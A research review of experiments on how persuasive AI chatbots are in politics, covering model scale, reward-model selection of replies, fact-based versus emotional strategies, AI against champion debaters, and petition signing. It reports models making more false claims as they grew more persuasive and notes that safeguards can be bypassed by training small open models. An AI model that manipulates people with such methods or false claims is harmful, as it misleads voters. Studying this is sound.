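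A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 2.9 points more, so the gain per added parameter shrank as models grew. Comparisons between individual models suggest that size increases among the larger models added very little. Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers assumed to have at least 300 billion. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, though there were only ten of these, all of which had been persuasive in an earlier study.

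Even a constant gain per tenfold increase may be too optimistic. Of the other curves the researchers tried, the best fit was an S-shaped (log-logistic) one, which rises and then levels off. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 pp more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 pp more persuasive. A power law, which never levels off, would give a gain of up to 5 pp. The S-shaped curve was only slightly better at predicting the result for a model left out of the fit, with an average error of 1.40 pp compared with 1.51 pp for the power law. The data are therefore good evidence of diminishing returns, but weaker evidence that persuasiveness will level off just above that of 2024 models.

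### Coherence and staying on topic

The researchers then looked for what the larger models did better. They scored each message from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, addressing the right issue and arguing for the right side. Models that averaged 2 or less were not persuasive, while among those averaging between 2.5 and 3, persuasiveness rose rapidly with the score. After the researchers controlled for this score, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. Message length, reading difficulty, moral language and emotional language did not predict it either.

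Suppose a coherent message moves readers by 8 percentage points (pp) and an incoherent one has no effect. A small model that writes coherently 60% of the time averages 4.8 pp, and a larger model that always writes coherently averages 8 pp. The larger model gains 3.2 pp without making better arguments, and a still larger model cannot gain any more from coherence. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had the highest possible score.

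This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the score may correlate with other qualities that were not measured. The score also cannot distinguish a competent argument from a brilliant one. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may have persuasive abilities that they cannot use in a 200-word message.

Individual messages also differed much more than models did. After allowing for the issue, the model and its size, the messages' effects had a standard deviation of 3.4 pp, ten times that of the 2020 presidential ads. The best of ten such messages would be about 1.54 standard deviations above average, so a campaign that could identify it would gain about 5.2 pp over the average message. Some of that variation must come from small models' failed messages, so the gain with a good model would be smaller. But choosing well among a model's messages could easily matter more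 than using a model ten times the size.

### From messages to conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on 76,977 British adults, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested personalisation but were mainly about what makes AI persuasive in conversation. They covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position, exchanged two to ten messages with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although people could stop after two exchanges without losing their basic pay.

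Some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead of conversing with it. Conversation was 2.9 pp more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 3.6 pp more with GPT-4.5. The researchers report these as relative advantages of 41% and 52%, although the 6.1 pp effect they give for GPT-4o's message would make its advantage 48%. The smaller study *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had found no clear benefit from interaction. The larger sample provides stronger evidence of a benefit, at least among paid participants.

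### What more computing power added

In these experiments, the researchers measured a model's scale by the computing power used in its pre-training, the first and most general stage of training. That computing power is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. The table shows how much each tenfold increase in computing power added to the persuasive effect.

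| Models | Gain per tenfold increase | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The second row is the cleanest test of scale, because those models differed in scale but not in later training. Persuasiveness showed no sign of levelling off as models grew, since a flexible curve predicted the results no better than a straight line. Conversation may give larger models more chance to use their abilities than a short message does.

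The third row covers the kind of model most people use. Its interval includes both zero and 1.59, so the result does not rule out an effect of scale. Companies train their models differently after pre-training, which could hide such an effect. The four most advanced models in the experiments show how much these differences matter. The computing figures are estimates by outsiders, because the companies do not publish them.

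| Model | Estimated computing power (GPT-4o = 1) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 pp |
| Grok-3 (beta) | 12 | 9.05 pp |

The most persuasive of the four models was one of the two smallest. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the older one, although both had about the same scale. OpenAI's post-training must account for most of that difference, but which part of the post-training was responsible cannot be determined from the experiments.

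### Ten more points from scale alone

The average effect of the leading models was 10.6 pp. Suppose a developer wanted to add another 10 pp, nearly doubling it, by increasing scale and changing nothing else. At 1.59 pp per tenfold increase, this would take

10 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 6.3 tenfold increases, and 10^6.3 ≈ 2,000,000

The developer would need about two million times the computing power. If developers could increase computing power tenfold every two years from 2025, they would reach that level in about 2038. The required increase depends heavily on the slope. It would be about 50,000 times at the top of the interval (2.13 percentage points) and about two billion times at the bottom (1.07 percentage points).

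Extrapolating from scale alone is a poor way to forecast how persuasive AI will become, because developers will change other things too. OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4o's persuasive effect by 3.5 percentage points in under eight months. Achieving the same gain through scale alone would take 2.2 tenfold increases in computing power, or about 160 times as much. The calculation also excludes any computing power used for training after pre-training.

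The forecast could also be too high. Nobody has tested models anywhere near that scale, and the trend may flatten before models reach it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that some theories of communication predict hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded.

### Training AI to choose persuasive replies

OpenAI presumably trained GPT-4o to be generally useful, not to win political arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training models specifically to persuade. They first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this produced no clear gain in persuasion (0.26 percentage points).

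Their second method used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a possible reply would move a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. Campaigners similarly test many ads and run the best one, but this method replaced the test audience with a prediction and chose again at every turn.

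The method added 2.32 percentage points to an average effect of 7.3 for two open models from Meta's Llama family. The effect of the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took about 50 times as much computing power to pre-train. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* likewise concludes that people with modest resources can make a small, widely available model as persuasive as a large commercial one.

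The gain was much smaller with the companies' own models, at 0.63 pp on an average effect of 9.8 pp. One experiment found no gain and another found 0.80 pp. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, which gave the reward model less to choose between. Under the bell-curve calculation used for the campaign ads, halving the differences between drafts would halve the possible gain. Going from 12 drafts to 20 would increase it by only 15%, because the best draft would be on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.63.

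A better version of the method could probably gain more. In these experiments, all the drafts at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy. Letting the reward model also choose between strategies would give it more varied drafts. Training it on more conversations could also make its predictions more accurate.

### Facts worked better than stories or values

The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight instructions. One told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each described one approach, such as telling stories or saying that similar people agree. The last described all six approaches and let the model choose.

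Telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.60 pp against 8.34 for the plain instruction. The next-best instruction beat the plain one by 1.37 pp. Two approaches did significantly worse than the plain instruction:

- moral reframing, which connects a policy to the listener's own moral values
- deep canvassing, which worked for human canvassers when arguments alone did not

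The researchers suggest that people may find an AI less empathetic than a person, which would put such methods at a disadvantage. A nine-minute text chat also leaves little time for arguments if the model spends the first half asking questions. The result therefore applies to these models in short conversations and is weak evidence about the methods in general. The experiments also barely test outrage, because none of the approaches centred on making people angry.

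Models tended to be more persuasive when their instructions led them to make more fact-checkable claims, by about 0.30 percentage points for each additional claim. But the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and telling a model to use evidence may also change the tone and structure of its responses.

### Newer models do not all respond the same way

Later experiments suggest that the best instruction depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people in August and November 2025. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The study compared the information instruction used by Hackenburg and colleagues with a plain one.

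In the November experiment, every chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows how many more people switched between supporting and not supporting the policy than in a control group. These figures count people, so they can't be compared with average shifts on a 0–100 scale.

| Model | Both instructions together | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
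| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 pp | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 pp | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 pp | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 pp | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

The margins of error are wide, mainly because the effects varied widely between issues and sides. The comparison is clearer on the minimum wage, where Claude moved opinion by 16.7 pp and Grok by 10.7 pp, each with a margin of error of about 2.7 pp. GPT-5 had the largest effect of the four models with the plain instruction and the smallest with the information instruction. GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information instruction in August, so GPT-5's result is less likely to be a fluke.

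Chen and colleagues then had a language model rate the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no association with how much people changed their views. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest positive association, and challenging the person's position had the strongest negative one. However, a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person has started to agree, or challenge the person's position because they still disagree. These associations therefore do not refute the randomised finding from earlier experiments that telling models to use facts made them more persuasive, but they give a reason to doubt that it will help every new model.

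The chatbots also did better than real campaign advertising. On immigration, they raised support by an average of 20.3 pp, compared with 13.5 pp for a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 pp, compared with an estimated 5.9 pp for an ad in an earlier study. The chatbot wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation, many more than a short video could hold, so the longer, interactive format may explain much of the difference.

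Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. They may be right, since an earlier study in a similar setting found no significant difference in persuasiveness between Claude 3.5 and humans. But the participants changed between studies, and Chen and colleagues did not test an older model alongside the new ones, which would have been better evidence.

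### Using every method together

To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the best combination of model, instruction, training and personalisation. They used machine learning to predict which combinations would work best, then measured the effect of the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects. They predicted each conversation's effect without using its own result, so that conversations would not be selected because of chance results.

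These conversations moved people by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2 points. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on this study and a related one, Argyle judged AI an effective but not extraordinary persuader.

The 15.9 pp figure is an estimate of the best result from methods available in early 2025, not a limit on what AI can do. Nobody built a system specifically to combine these methods. The estimate is also based on only 500 conversations, so it could be off by 2 or 3 pp if answers varied as much as in the earlier examples. It is still 5.3 pp above the average for the leading models, a gain that would take about 2,000 times the computing power to achieve through scale alone.

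### Voters in three presidential and parliamentary elections

Most of these experiments were about policies, and people are easier to persuade about policies than about which candidate to choose. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). They randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election.

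Conversations with AI chatbots shifted candidate preferences by more than video ads typically do. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that in the US, about six minutes of conversation moved people by up to nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The 2020 presidential ads had an average effect of 0.85 percentage points in surveys taken immediately after viewing, though the survey questions were different. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the AI seemed to work better on people who initially opposed its candidate than on those who already agreed, and that factual arguments worked better than discussing the candidates' personalities.

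Lin and colleagues also barred the AI from using facts in some conversations, to see how much facts contributed. Chen and colleagues object that this ban might make a model worse at conversation generally, in which case the missing facts would explain only part of any loss of persuasiveness. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and their answers are not votes. As with campaign ads, the effect in a real election could be far smaller.

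### More persuasive models were less accurate

A model that relies on facts to persuade may get them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the British conversations and had a language model with web search rate their accuracy. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

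The share was lower where the AI was more persuasive. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Changes in training mostly showed the same trade-off:

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older version | +3.5 pp | −12.5 pp |
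| Adding the reward model to open models | +2.3 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 pp (not significant) | +4.9 pp |

In the most persuasive conversations, the AI made an average of 22.5 claims, of which roughly seven (30%) were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

The false claims may have been a side effect of making more claims rather than the cause of persuasion. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Telling one model to make information up also did not make it more persuasive, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades people.

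Telling an AI to be truthful may not stop it from making false claims. The AI in Lin and colleagues' experiments made some despite such instructions, and Petrova reports that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai worry that gaps in models' knowledge could therefore spread more misinformation in favor of one side than the other, without anyone intending it.

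### Arguing for conspiracy theories

On most policy questions, an AI can find true facts to support either side, so conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether persuasion depends on the truth. In experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory. In the paper's first version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, GPT-4o raised belief by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference.

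Debunking did have some advantages. It produced more large changes of belief, and a later corrective conversation reversed the effect of the AI's arguments for a conspiracy. Debunking also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while arguments for a conspiracy had little effect on the posts, even though they had changed what people believed. People who come to believe a conspiracy theory after talking to an AI may therefore not pass it on, at least not immediately.

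Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies. Falsehoods seem to matter more here than in the policy debates, presumably because few facts support a false theory. The same instruction could therefore help prevent models from persuading people of untrue things. It would do less to stop someone from using true but one-sided information to win support for a policy.

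A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for the conspiracies. But a company's safeguards only restrict people who use its models, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that someone can bypass them entirely by training a small open model to persuade.

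## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Studies of older models found that AI persuades people about as well as other people do. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero. But the results varied widely between studies, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. A newer study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people at persuading others to choose particular answers to quiz questions, even though the human persuaders could earn bonuses. However, those persuaders were ordinary online workers, and AI would have to beat the best human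 persuaders to count as superhuman.

### The contest

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger opponents in 18,978 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of the four experiments, people in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The ten policies included keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and returning museum objects to the countries they came from. Software randomly assigned each participant to a human or an AI persuader without telling them which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers told them to rely on information.

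The weakest human persuaders were ordinary online workers. To find talented amateurs, the researchers also ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to use, so they could favour ones they expected to argue well, and they earned £30 an hour for about eight hours of research beforehand.

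| Human persuaders | Number | Pay | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Best tournament entrants | 87 | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
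| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

AI's average effect across the three experiments was 12.9 percentage points (pp). Its lead over each group has a margin of error of about 1.5 pp, so AI was clearly ahead of every group. The lead was larger among people who started out disagreeing with the policy, perhaps because people who already agree have less room to move. It was 8.7 pp for people a quarter of the way up the range of initial opinion and 3.7 pp for those three-quarters of the way up.

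Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

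### Why AI was ahead

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To see how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed one version of the AI to a reply every 92 seconds and limited it to about 51 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 pp, margin of error about 1.7), and it was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the unrestricted AI.

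The restriction mainly affected how informative the AI seemed. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much. They also found the restricted AI more human.

Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI's advantage comes from fitting more facts into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the human groups and versions of the AI, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in average effect. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the number of claims goes with the same gain. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so the gain is roughly

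4.2 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.6 pp per doubling

The estimate of 2.6 pp per doubling of claims may be too high, because the restriction changed the speed and length of the replies as well as the number of claims. The debaters' results also suggest that facts are not the whole explanation. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. The restricted AI therefore made roughly 2.6 times as many claims as the coached debaters. At 2.6 pp per doubling, it should have beaten them by about 3.6 pp, but they tied. Either the debaters chose better facts or something else in their messages made up for having fewer. Comparing the unrestricted AI with the debaters before coaching gives a gain of only about 1.3 pp per doubling.

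Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who finds the role of facts reassuring. He argues that if persuasion requires evidence, reality limits what anyone can be persuaded of. That is only partly true, because a claim that can be fact-checked may still be false. In these experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

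### How many more facts can a person read?

In the earlier British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim added a constant 0.30 percentage points (pp). At that rate, the 25 extra claims made by the unrestricted AI should have added 7.5 pp, not 4.2. On the logarithmic curve, one more claim adds 0.30 pp when the conversation has 12 claims but only 0.10 pp when it has 37. The earlier linear estimate may therefore describe the steeper part of a curve that flattens as the number of claims increases.

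Reading time limits how far along that curve an AI can go. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most people between 175 and 300. At the average speed, a typical AI reply takes about 74 seconds to read. A typical conversation had six turns, so the AI's side came to about 1,760 words, or seven and a half minutes of reading. Reading therefore takes up about half of the conversation, and the participant also needs time to think and reply.

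The table extends the estimate of 2.6 percentage points per doubling beyond what the researchers tested. The unrestricted AI used about 48 words per claim, and the restricted one used about 26.

| Claims | Predicted effect | Reading time at 48 words per claim | Reading time at 26 words per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 12.9 pp | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 74 | 15.5 pp | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |
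| 148 | 18.1 pp | 30 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 296 | 20.7 pp | 59 minutes | 32 minutes |

An AI that wrote more concisely could double its number of claims without taking much more of the reader's time. But adding 10 percentage points would take about 530 claims, or one to two hours of reading, and more than 7,000 claims at the lower estimate of 1.3 points per doubling. Reading the text aloud would not help, because listeners' comprehension falls more quickly once speech exceeds about 275 words per minute, according to a review cited by Brysbaert.

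The limit applies only to making more claims of the same quality. A more capable AI could find the fact that matters most to a particular reader, or spread its case over several conversations. Future gains would depend on choosing better claims, which is harder than writing more of them.

### Persuading people to give away £1

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers tried to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, which had worked in an earlier study of behaviour.

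On average, people who talked to the AI gave 17p more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6p more. The AI persuaded more people to donate and increased the average gift among donors. The researchers describe the AI as nearly three times as effective, but that ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been anywhere from nothing to 13p. The 11p difference between the AI and the canvassers is more reliable, with a plausible range of 6p to 15p.

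This is better evidence than a changed answer on a survey, since the participants gave up real money. But they could lose at most £1, which they had just received. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) argues that the paper overstates this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble ordinary donations. The firm's real donors had given about £36.50 each, by the figures above. Someone deciding whether to give that much of their own money has more reason to resist, and the AI's lead could shrink or grow.

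### Most of the effect fades

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back for a follow-up survey. By then, a median of ten months had passed since the conversations in the first two experiments and five months since those in the third. AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. If the debaters' effect shrank in the same proportion, the AI's lead over them would have fallen from 4.6 pp to about 0.7 pp.

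People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and could again give any part of it to Save the Children. The researchers could no longer detect any effect of the original conversation.

In the earlier British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by about 60% a month, only 1% would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. The 15% in the later study suggests that most of the fading happens early and that a small part of the effect lasts much longer, though the two studies used different models and policies. A campaign would therefore gain far more from conversations in the last week before a vote than from the same conversations months earlier.

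In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats talked with a chatbot for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made Democrats warmer towards them, but most of that effect had gone a week later. It lasted best among the most extreme partisans.

Linch describes a longer-lasting effect from a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. Conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. Correcting a specific false belief may have a more lasting effect than changing an opinion on a policy, because people keep hearing arguments about the policy from their party and friends.

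*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports no fading after two weeks. It used an index of how far people's moral judgements moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. The difference between people who talked to the persuasive chatbot and those who talked to a neutral one was 0.11 immediately and 0.13 two weeks later. But only about 50 people took part, and the later difference was barely statistically significant after the researchers removed two outliers. The study is some evidence that the effect lasted, but it can't show that the effect grew.

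Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of single conversations. People who use a chatbot every day could hear the same case again before the effect of the last conversation has faded. These experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether each conversation adds less than the last.

### How much room is there above the best people?

One argument is that AI has little room to surpass people at persuasion. People have gained food, allies and mates by persuading each other for as long as they have had language, so natural selection has had a long time to improve the skill and to make listeners wary. People did not evolve to do advanced mathematics, so on this view AI should surpass them at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion.

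The opposing argument starts with the few religious founders, political leaders and salespeople who have been far more persuasive than most people could ever be. Each of them fails with many listeners, but different listeners respond to different persuaders. An AI that learned all their methods, and could tell which one would work on a particular person, might persuade most people most of the time without any new method.

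The differences between human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were small. Coached champion debaters had an effect only 5.0 pp larger than that of random online workers. Within each group, the standard deviation of individual ability was roughly 0.7 pp. (The estimate for the debaters was zero, so the researchers used the average across groups.) If debaters' ability followed a bell curve with that spread, the best of a million would be about 3.4 pp above the average and have an effect of 11.7 pp, still below the AI's 12.9 pp. None of the 275 people had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

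This is evidence that extraordinary talent is uncommon, at least in this format, but only weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The debaters averaged about 18 conversations each before coaching. If changes in opinion vary by 20 percentage points from one participant to another, 18 conversations can measure one debater's ability only to within about 9 points. The method for estimating each debater's ability also pulls uncertain results towards the group average, so a single outstanding persuader could look ordinary. And if only one person in a million is that persuasive, a sample of 275 would almost certainly include none.

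Even if persuaders differ little in their average effects, an AI could gain a lot by imitating whichever one works best on each listener. Suppose ten persuaders each move a different tenth of the population by 50 percentage points and everyone else by 3. Each has an average effect of 7.7 points, so a researcher comparing averages would find no difference between them, but an AI that imitated the right persuader for each listener would have an average effect of 50 points. To test for this, researchers would have to pair the same kinds of listener with many different persuaders and look for unusually good matches. The small gains from tailored messages make such a large effect unlikely.

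Historical examples of persuasive leaders can also be misleading, because a leader's success has many causes. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) estimated how Adolf Hitler's speeches between 1927 and 1933 affected local support for the Nazis. The effect was negligible except in the 1932 presidential runoff, which followed a short, intense and one-sided campaign, according to The Forward's *Hitler's Speeches May Not Have Helped Nazis Ascend to Power*. Local comparisons can miss part of a speech's influence, though, because newspapers and party members spread its message to towns Hitler never visited. They also reveal little about his ability to win over allies and build a movement, which may matter more to a leader's rise than persuading voters at a rally.

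These experiments also pose a difficulty for the evolutionary argument, because AI beat every group by several points, so human persuaders were not at the limit of what was possible in a text chat. AI could write 294 words in less than a second, which evolution could not have prepared people to do. When AI had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it was no better than they were, which fits the claim that the best people already use their words about as well as AI does. But this result covers only current models, which mostly write long messages. A later model with better judgement about what to say in 51 words could still beat the debaters.

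### Speech, relationships and attention

The text format particularly handicapped the human persuaders. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute. Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023), in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, found that people talking about their daily lives spoke at about 176 to 180 words a minute. At that speed, a debater could say about 280 words in the 95 seconds it took to write 54, nearly as many as the AI put in a reply. The debaters also had to compose every message during the conversation, because the software blocked pasting and stopped them from typing while they waited for an answer. In a real campaign, they could have pasted prepared text.

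If AI's lead comes mainly from the amount of text it can deliver, the lead should be smaller in speech. It might not disappear, because AI can recall more facts than a person and may fit more of them into each sentence. There is little direct evidence. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), AI persuaded people in spoken conversations, but the test had only 24 participants, who could also read a transcript, and no human persuaders for comparison.

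The persuaders in the experiments were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so neither the canvassers nor the AI could draw on a shared past. A doctor, a sister or a trusted colleague could, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know. A single chat also can't test other abilities that Linch counts as persuasion, such as building a reputation, keeping a deception going for months or persuading a group to act together.

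The participants received about £12 an hour, and most stayed for the whole argument. Stafford points out that 14 minutes of sincere engagement is more than most people give to views they oppose. Outside an experiment, people can close the window after the first message, and a longer reply with more facts may make them leave sooner.

These gaps explain why Linch rates the same systems so differently across settings. Linch puts AI in mid-2026 between professionals and the very best humans in short laboratory conversations, but only between the median person and the median professional elsewhere. One reason for the lower rating is that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted AI about as quickly as other office work has, and much more slowly than software engineering has.

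## AI systems that appeal to emotion or are trained to win an audience

AI seems to have beaten champion debaters mainly by fitting more facts into each conversation. Experiments in which AI appeals to emotion are rarer, as are those that measure what people do instead of what they think, but one pair of experiments does both.

### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get British adults to sign real petitions. Across two experiments, 14,779 participants gave 17,950 responses. The petitions came from groups such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and Compassion in World Farming, and covered subjects including facial recognition and child poverty.

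Participants chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. The researchers told the model to persuade them to sign a particular petition without revealing this aim. A control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. Everyone could then sign by going to a separate website, entering their name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation. The researchers counted people as signers only if they completed every step.

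The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025 and by 19.7 points in March 2026. In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation 8p more of their bonus, or 4.9% of it. They could raise more money for it by clicking a button up to 100 times, but the AI added only 2.3 clicks, and this result depended on the child poverty petition. AI therefore seems to have had less influence on actions that required money or effort.

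Both experiments included the same instruction to give people facts about the issue. It raised signing by about 12 percentage points in the first experiment and 16 in the second, which used newer models. The newer models may not explain the larger effect, because the researchers also replaced two of the eight petitions and recruited a new sample, and either change could account for the difference.

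The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With only eight strategies, the true correlation in the second experiment could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so these figures alone are weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated.

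The results for factual arguments are more convincing. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Strategies that people said taught them more also changed their opinions more, but did not produce more signatures. So an AI that wins debates by making many factual claims may have no special advantage at getting people to act.

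### What the emotional strategy added

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight strategies. For the "emotional activation" strategy, they told the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage by using vivid imagery, taking the viewpoint of the people affected, and emphasizing injustice.

| Strategy | Rise in signing |
|---|---|
| Any mixture of the other seven | 23.7 pp |
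| Help the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Move from small commitments to a pledge | 20.6 pp |
| Arouse empathy and moral outrage | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Tell the person they are someone who acts on their values | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Ask them to imagine regretting not acting | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Explain what one person's action achieves | between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
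| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 pp |

The overall average of 19.7 pp implies that the four strategies in the middle averaged about 19 pp, so emotional activation probably had an effect close to that. Participants' ratings suggest that it aroused emotion, but emotional activation still did no better than helping people make a plan. Since the instruction combined empathy with outrage, the effect of outrage alone is unknown.

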